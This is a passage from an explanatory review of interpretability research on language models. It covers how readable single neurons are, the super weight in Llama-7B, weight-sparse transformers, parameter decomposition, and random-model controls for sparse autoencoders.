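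One of the paper's examples has the same difficulty. An article reported that General Electric had shed 30,000 workers. For a question about national employment, features for unemployment made up 8% of the activation shown. But some of those workers were in businesses the company had sold, so they may have kept their jobs. Chen and colleagues caution against treating the fall in staff as an equal fall in national employment. The unemployment label doesn't show whether the model makes that distinction.

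In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), quantitative analysts at Barclays, try to follow financial predictions through the layers of GPT-2. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to find the most likely next word. For "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely", the early layers favoured "fall" over "rise", and this reversed from about layer 5. When "recession risk" replaced "good earnings", the model moved towards "fall" and "decline". Tatsat and Shater describe this as the deeper layers refining the model's judgement, but a model that had only learned which words tend to follow "good earnings" could produce the same pattern.

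They also looked for the attention heads responsible by copying activations from a run on a correct sentence into a run on a corrupted one. Heads in layers 8 and 10 of GPT-2 small had the strongest positive effects. In their example, however, the two sentences differ only in the last word, which is "increase" in one and "decrease" in the other. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations before the last word would be the same in both runs. A test of whether the model connects revenue with share prices should change the premise in the corrupted sentence, from "revenue grows" to "revenue shrinks", and leave the outcome for the model to predict.

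A similar comparison would work for a sparse feature. One text could describe prices rising because a drought has ruined the harvest, and another could describe them rising because households are spending a tax rebate. The two can share most of their vocabulary, but the drought reduces output while the rebate may increase it. A feature for inflation could fire equally on both texts, but a feature for demand-driven inflation should fire only on the second, even if that text never uses the word "demand". Removing the demand-driven feature should change the model's forecast of output for the second text but not for the first.

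## Single neurons: how many have one readable meaning

Neurons were an obvious place to look for concepts because they are already part of the language model, whereas researchers have to train a second network to find sparse features. But a 2023 survey found a good description for only 1.7% of the neurons in one GPT-2 model, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, a researcher who had worked on that survey estimated that about 70% of the same model's neurons have one main meaning. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from how he examined the neurons and what he counted as one meaning.

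### Clear cases in GPT-2

GPT-2 has to produce "a" or "an" before it produces the noun that follows. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that determines which one it produces. Their prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after which the model favours "an". With "lemon" in place of "apple", it favours "a". They then ran the lemon version again with some of its activations replaced by those from the apple version, a technique called activation patching.

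Miller and Neo measured the effect by the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a". Suppose the difference is 2 for the apple prompt and −4 for the lemon prompt. If patching one neuron raises the lemon prompt's difference to −1, it has recovered 3 of the 6 points, or 50%. They found a single neuron in layer 31, out of 5,120 in that layer, that recovered 50%.

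This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron to choose "an". It doesn't show how the model predicts that the next noun will be "apple", and the other half of the difference must come from elsewhere. The neuron would be hard to name from the preceding text, since "an" can follow almost anything, but its effect on the output makes its meaning much clearer.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started from properties of text instead. They labelled texts for over 100 properties, such as being in French or containing a particular programming language, and fitted sparse probes in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are the same k-sparse probes later used to find feature splitting, but with neurons as inputs. When k is 1, the probe's score measures how well the best single neuron detects the property.

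Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to specialise in broad properties, such as the language of a passage, while the early layers more often used combinations of neurons. For a word pair such as "social security", each relevant neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, so only several together could identify the pair. A high score for one neuron doesn't show what else it responds to. For example, a neuron that perfectly separates French from English could also fire on Latin, and a test containing no Latin would miss this.

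In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested whether training a model again would produce the same neurons. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens of text, only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These included alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Each responds most strongly to its letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter.

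The alphabet neurons recur across training runs, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run. But recurring neurons are not a representative sample. The researchers found that these neurons usually had clear meanings, which doesn't show whether the other 95% or more are readable.

### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

Estimating how many neurons are readable requires examining neurons that weren't chosen for being interesting. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron and then predict its activations from the description. They scored the descriptions by simulator correlation, the correlation between predicted and actual activations, using some passages that activated the neuron strongly and others chosen at random. Researchers soon applied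 this score to sparse features too.

A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions explain about half the variance in the activations (0.7² = 0.49). By that standard, GPT-4 described 5,203 neurons well, or 1.7%. Scores were generally lower when all the test passages were random.

As with sparse features, a neuron could miss this standard only because GPT-4 described it badly. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a ten-token passage, just before the word "boat", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "boat". GPT-4 will then predict the activation one token too late. The correlation for that passage will be −0.11, although the neuron has one clear role and the description is nearly right.

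High scores were not entirely reliable either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They tested whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its description and on no other text. They also changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model handles the described concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the activations had little or none of the expected effect.

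The two results are compatible because a description can predict strong activations well while missing many weaker ones, as the Arabic feature showed, and other neurons may have the same function as the one that researchers change. So 1.7% may underestimate the share of neurons with one meaning, because GPT-4 missed some, and overestimate the share that correspond closely to a concept.

### Growth by association

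On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons and the connections between them are the right units to study, so researchers don't need to untangle the network first.

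Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others made it a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they share the V shape.

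Cammarata also argues that the same 2020 paper's example of superposition was an error. The example was a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and he and Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination. He now finds that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows this pattern.

For language models, he proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

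Under superposition, two concepts would share a neuron only because they seldom interfere. Many other pairings would work equally well, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings would be almost no help in predicting the others. With recursive generalization, each new meaning is similar to an earlier one, although the first and last may be very different.

The two explanations also make different predictions about small networks. Superposition implies that in a network with fewer neurons, each neuron will respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, after changing its design to help deep layers learn. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. He considers 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret after the design changes, compared with almost none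 in the original.

This is evidence against arbitrary packing in one image model, but it doesn't show that superposition never occurs. The basic experiments by Elhage and colleagues used made-up features that were independent of one another, so the networks had no related concepts to group. Real text is full of related concepts, and a model might group those where it can and pack the rest together. Cammarata claims only that grouping is common enough for researchers to begin studying neurons directly.

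People may also find a connection between any two things if they look hard enough. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words too. This link is convincing because anyone can check it, whereas meanings such as "a V shape" or "a feeling of having found a bargain" leave more room for interpretation. One could measure the risk of false connections by mixing text that activates two unrelated neurons and counting how often a judge finds a single meaning in the mixture.

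Watching a neuron during training provides better evidence, since it can show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports finding the same pattern of growth wherever he has looked. But even if every extra meaning arises this way, it still makes the neuron a worse detector. If 60 of a neuron's 100 firings are on text containing "iy" and the other 40 are on "do it yourself", its precision for "iy" is 60%, even though the two are related.

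### The two poles of a neuron

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's figure of about 70% comes from a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, which he examined with modern AI tools. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He describes these audits as preliminary.

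A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, so in practice each has only a positive pole. Qwen3's neurons multiply two numbers together. If h is the vector that enters the feed-forward block, the activation is

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are two lists of learned weights. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the first factor, SiLU(g·h), acts as a gate. If g·h is 3, the gate's value is about 2.86. The activation a is then about 5.7 if u·h is 2, and about −5.7 if u·h is −2. The neuron adds the fixed vector w, multiplied by a, to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions.

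The two poles of a neuron, its positive and negative activations, can respond to different things. A neuron might activate positively on legal contracts and negatively on recipes, so that it has two meanings even though each pole has only one. If every neuron in a model were like this, 100% of poles would have a single meaning, but 0% of neurons would. Even if a neuron counted as readable whenever both its poles were, 90% readable poles would give only 81% readable neurons, assuming the two poles' readability is independent.

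| Estimate | Model | What it counts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | GPT-4's description explains about half the variance in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, possibly with small related offshoots |

The comparison within GPT-2 XL is the most useful because both results are for the same model. Sampling error explains little of the difference, since with 500 neurons the true share that would pass the same judgement is probably between 66% and 74%. The rest comes from better tools and an easier requirement. In 2023, a description had to predict how strongly the neuron fired on each token. "One main meaning" requires only that a judge can see what most of the activations have in common, so a neuron could pass even if nobody could predict how strongly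 it would fire on a new sentence.

Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring new descriptions of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 method, or by applying the 2026 judgement to the old descriptions. Thezvi also concludes that interpretability has not risen from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like basis.

The number of meanings found in a neuron also depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each has one meaning if only strong activations count, but may have several if all of them do. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. His tool hadn't shown this because it looked only at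 earlier text.

Neurons appear to have more meanings when finer differences are counted. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a system of language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into simple conditions and group the similar ones. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the system found an average of about five groups per neuron. One neuron, for example, might have separate groups for causation and for the use of prepositions. The five groups could still be variations on one main function, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata, but it shows that the number of meanings depends heavily on how they are divided.

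### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still seem to have more than one, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

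Cammarata concedes part of this in a long note to his essay. He writes that the share depends on the threshold and on what one views as a single thing, and that he kept a number only because early readers felt lost without one. In the sets he examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, though the samples were small. He thinks it matters much more why several things share a neuron than how many there are.

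That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to understand how networks learn. If two meanings share a neuron because they are related, each is a clue to the other, which would be useful even if Nanda is right to call the neuron polysemantic. The answer is less satisfactory for deciding whether a neuron represents one particular human concept, because "related" covers both a narrow concept with a few odd exceptions and a loose family of meanings that people would never put under one name.

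Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and a correct description of each neuron alone would not reveal this. He therefore wants explanations of how neurons connect to form circuits.

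The two agree more on this point than the headlines suggest. Cammarata proposes studying circuits as well as neurons. He expects the work to get easier, as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. These limits could help expose wrong descriptions, but they can't guarantee a complete account. Nobody knows how many combinations of neurons matter, whereas a crossword has a known number of squares and a single solution.

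### Circuits made of neurons

Several months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can be useful units for tracing circuits. They used gradients to estimate which neurons affect an answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do.

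*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. Each of these features has encoder and decoder directions that align with one neuron, and its activations follow that neuron's. The strongest neuron activations explain most of the model's computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The remaining transcoder features vary between training runs and don't match how the feed-forward block's output responds to small changes in its input, but they represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does.

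Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks (the experts) for each token. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations, which partly justifies concentrating on them.

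To count a neuron's roles, the study traced what makes the neuron fire in each context and how later parts of the model use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest, and the others had only a few important modes. The study describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

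Modes are more objective than a judge's sense of what a set of passages has in common, but they measure something slightly different. A neuron that promotes "an" could have one mode despite firing on texts about every subject. The result is therefore stronger evidence that neurons have few roles than that each corresponds to one familiar concept.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that make the neuron fire. This test is fairly easy, since random text is rarely about Colorado. Passages about neighbouring states would be a better check.

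In their harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones a model had predicted from the description. They estimated the most damage that any such replacement could repair, and this one repaired 73% of it. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had found that the descriptions they tested had almost no causal value, so these results are an improvement, at least for strong activations.

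### What neurons add to the output

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found such a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the name "John" in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the texts that activate it, the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and religion, and an automatic description based on those texts doesn't mention "John".

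Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons with one meaning, so it can't be compared with the figures of 70% or 90%. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself", for example, has two meanings but would usually respond to only one at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Correctly interpreting one neuron is therefore not enough to locate all the model's information about a subject.

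The number of neurons that researchers would have to read also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. These shares are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues needed for their mixture-of-experts model. The test did not measure whether the neurons are readable, but explaining a single prediction from a large model could mean reading very many of them.

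A few well-chosen neurons may be enough to detect a particular concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the vectors that these neurons write to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods. Trained classifiers have an advantage in detection because they can combine many neurons to fit the boundary that people have drawn around "harmful", whereas a single neuron has only the boundary that the model learned.

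## Single parameters and components made of weights

In GPT-2 small, each neuron has 768 weights that determine what makes it fire and another 768 that determine what it adds to the residual stream. A full account of a model would have to explain these weights as well as the activations, and the smallest unit to explain is a single weight. Ablation can show whether a weight matters, but a weight can be essential to a model without representing any concept.

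### One weight that ruins Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one particular weight in layer 2 of Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 6 is as bad as choosing among six equally likely tokens.

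| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

The super weight connects one neuron to one number in the residual stream. The neuron's activation is already unusually large, and the weight turns it into an enormous value that persists through all later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put this value back, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects. Removing the weight shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the weight the most likely next word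 is "the", at 9.0%.

The enormous value has the same size and appears at the same position whatever the prompt, so it can't distinguish a text about inflation from one about football, as a concept detector must. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares such values to bias terms, constants that a network adds regardless of its input. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), models with explicit bias parameters for this purpose don't develop these values.

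The trigger also seems to be a token's position rather than its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes neuron 7890, which responds to the first token of a text and stays suppressed afterwards. It feeds into dimension 2533 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues list the same coordinates for the super weight in Llama-2-7B, so this is probably the same connection. We can describe its role, which is unrelated to what the text is about.

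Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the published coordinates. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B. They then set the largest weights to zero in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the second test shows only that size is a poor way to find super weights. Yu and colleagues had found them by looking for spikes in activations, and had already reported that setting larger weights to zero could be harmless.

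Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence of variation. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for activation spikes in several of these models and removed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

A weight in an ordinary model usually takes part in many computations, which makes it hard to describe. OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have no such restriction. Removing only a circuit's parts severely impaired performance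 on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable. The figure of 16 doesn't reflect this loss, because the researchers compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, write only that such a model retains "some language modeling capability". They also describe a later design that loses less capability by combining a sparse core with a dense output stage. For existing dense models, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside the original, with linear maps that convert activations between the two. This could eventually help explain models that people use.

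Even in a small circuit, an individual weight may have no meaning of its own. To test this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify those places from the nearby tokens.

For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python code, the best program picked out the words "import" and "from". Removing the weight on all tokens raised the prediction loss by about 0.0004. Restoring it only on those two words reversed the whole increase, while restoring it only on the other tokens reversed none of it. To pass, a program had to pick out tokens that accounted for at least 75% of a weight's effect, with the remaining tokens accounting for no more than 25%. It could pick out at most half of all tokens, and it had to keep working on new text.

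| Model | Weights forced to zero | Share of non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | None | 0.4% |

The 12 to 31% range for sparse models in the paper's abstract comes from the paper's strictest test. The rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

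Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the test. Some of these weights may still have a clear role that the test missed, because the programs could refer only to nearby tokens. For example, a weight that matters only in conservative-sounding passages would fail, since no short list of tokens identifies such passages. The test can also find when a weight matters without showing what it does.

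When it works, describing individual weights can give more detail than describing the whole neuron. One neuron in the code model fires mostly on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The descriptions of these weights included separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

Almost no single weights in the dense models passed the test, so researchers need a different way to divide up an ordinary model's parameters. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original matrix, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

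Suppose a matrix W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). We can write it as the sum of piece A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and piece B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Input | Output of W | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads the input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. A adds the two input numbers and writes the result along (2, 2). B subtracts the second number from the first and writes the result along (1, −1). One piece is enough for each of the first two inputs, although all four entries of W are used in both cases.

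The best way to split W depends on the inputs. If the usual inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), both A and B would be needed for each one. Splitting W into its two columns would be better, since each input would then need only one column.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire study, find such pieces by training. The language model itself stays fixed, and the procedure works as follows:

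1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, and penalise a large remainder.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential).
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1. An essential piece keeps its full strength, while a removable one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with these altered matrices and penalise any change in its next-token probabilities. Choose some of the multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
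5. Penalise the total importance, so that few pieces count as essential at each token. Add a further penalty on pieces that are important very often, because such a piece may combine several unrelated functions.

The fourth step is the strictest. Suppose we add two pieces to the example, one with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (−5, 0) and (0, 0). All four pieces still add up to W. Removing both new pieces together changes nothing, so they would look unnecessary in a simple test. But removing only the first changes the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (−1, 4). The method must therefore count both as important, which raises the penalty and discourages solutions that contain such pieces.

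Two earlier methods led to this one. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in early 2025, introduced the idea with components that each spanned the whole network, so it required a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one pieces and removed them at random, but did not search for the most damaging combinations of removals. Both studies focused mainly on toy models.

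### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Braun and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 pieces and left out the matrices for embeddings and output scores. Of these pieces, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of those, or about 2%, per token.

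To test the pieces, they compared the model's prediction loss under different removals.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The differences look small, but the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The pieces marked as important therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

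The search for damaging combinations caused much bigger changes. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities was 0.83 (0 means no difference). After 320 steps, it was 40. Removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore ruins the output. Braun and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every possible search, because a search could also exploit tiny random interactions that have no role in normal use.

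Many pieces had readable meanings. In the second layer's attention matrices, one piece responded to "it", one to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". To compare pieces with transcoder features, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with the pieces as with features from transcoders trained in the standard way, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

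The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders used more features. Narrow copies of a general piece would fail the removal test, because the test can switch several of them on at once and make their combined output too large.

Since each piece writes along one direction, researchers can also edit it. Braun and colleagues took a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete a surprised face with an "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose emoticons because the model had several pieces devoted to them, so other concepts may be harder to edit.

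### How many pieces explain one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues traced two main routes to this prediction. One starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The other carries information from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer. Removing the final attention piece on the second route made "his" the model's top prediction, which is good evidence that the model uses that route.

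The researchers first looked for the smallest set of pieces that could produce "her" with everything else removed. Six pieces were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, and the same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit built to withstand this search needed 150 pieces, and it gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the search. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the routes to other words, as the intact model must.

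Braun and colleagues think much of the research on circuits has this problem, because few studies test for damaging combinations. OpenAI's researchers also found their circuits by pruning. Their comparison of sparse and dense models is still useful because they pruned both in the same way, but the circuits in both might be larger under a stricter test.

In the princess example, what researchers can claim about a concept depends on the unit they study. Nobody has linked femaleness to one of this model's weights. A single piece on the route from "princess" responds to female names and text about women, but also to unrelated text, some of it scientific, so it would be an imprecise detector of femaleness. Even this one piece, which comes from a feed-forward matrix, takes 3,840 numbers to specify (768 for one direction and 3,072 for the other). The 150-piece circuit gives a fuller account, but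 only of one word in one sentence.

Part of that account also applies to similar sentences. The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess circuit at the same positions. Braun and colleagues hope to combine such explanations into an account of the whole model, but are unsure whether the current pieces are robust enough. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. They have not yet applied the method to a larger language model.

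## Controls: untrained models, repeated runs and simpler methods

Suppose researchers train an SAE on a language model and find that 80 of 100 sampled features have a readable meaning. If they also find 75 readable features in an SAE trained on a model with random weights, the count of 80 is little evidence that the first model learned anything. Training may still account for more than five of the 80 features, because the two models may have different kinds of feature.

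The random model is a null model, a version of the experiment without what the researchers are testing for. A random transformer still receives real text, split by the same tokeniser, and still has attention heads and feed-forward blocks. If it gives the same score as a trained model, the text, tokeniser and architecture are enough to produce that score. Hewitt and Liang's random tags serve as a null model for probes.

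### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on four altered versions:

- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in every matrix, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the originals
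- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place
- the trained model with a new random vector for each token every time it occurs, so that the model can't tell which token it is reading

The researchers expected only the last version to score at chance. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama-3.1-70B describe each one. Llama then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

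For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random models overlapped, while the version with changing token vectors scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the descriptions of random-model features scored relatively low. This fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

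Random models can have readable features because a token starts from the same vector each time it occurs. The random layers transform this vector in much the same way, so an SAE can learn a feature for that one token. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on "papers". Llama's description of it mentions academic papers and court documents, but one of the three strongest examples is about abrasive papers. In a model with random weights throughout, another feature fires on "Christian", in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Llama described it as responding to proper nouns and words related to religion or technology. Someone looking for a concept of religion might have accepted this feature even though the model had learned nothing about religion.

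To see which features needed training, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

A feature for the word "red" is therefore no evidence of learning, since we would expect to find one in a random model too. A feature that fires on "red", "scarlet" and "crimson" would be much better evidence, because random embeddings give these words nothing in common. The version with trained embeddings is a stricter comparison, since word vectors alone contain some information about which colours are alike.

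Llama described one feature in layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B as responding to economic concepts, development and business. In all three of its strongest examples, the feature fires on "Development" in names that contain "Economic Development". It may respond to economic ideas in general, but these examples would look the same if it responded only to that phrase. Testing it on passages about growth or investment that don't contain "Development" would help to show which is true.

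Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work so well on random models. One is that the input is already a sum of a few directions out of many, and a random network preserves this. Suppose a vector x equals Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same, so an SAE could still recover it.

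The other explanation is that random networks make activations look sparser than their inputs. To test this, the researchers packed 512 made-up sparse features into 256 dimensions and compared them with random noise. SAEs represented the made-up data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network produced some of the sparsity. The researchers do not determine which explanation matters more in transformers.

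These results undermine average description scores as evidence of learning, but they don't affect ablation results in the same way. Removing the feature for "short" made Gemma-2-2B worse at naming the word's first letter. A model with random weights can't name first letters, so ablation couldn't cause the same drop. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

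### The same data with a different random seed

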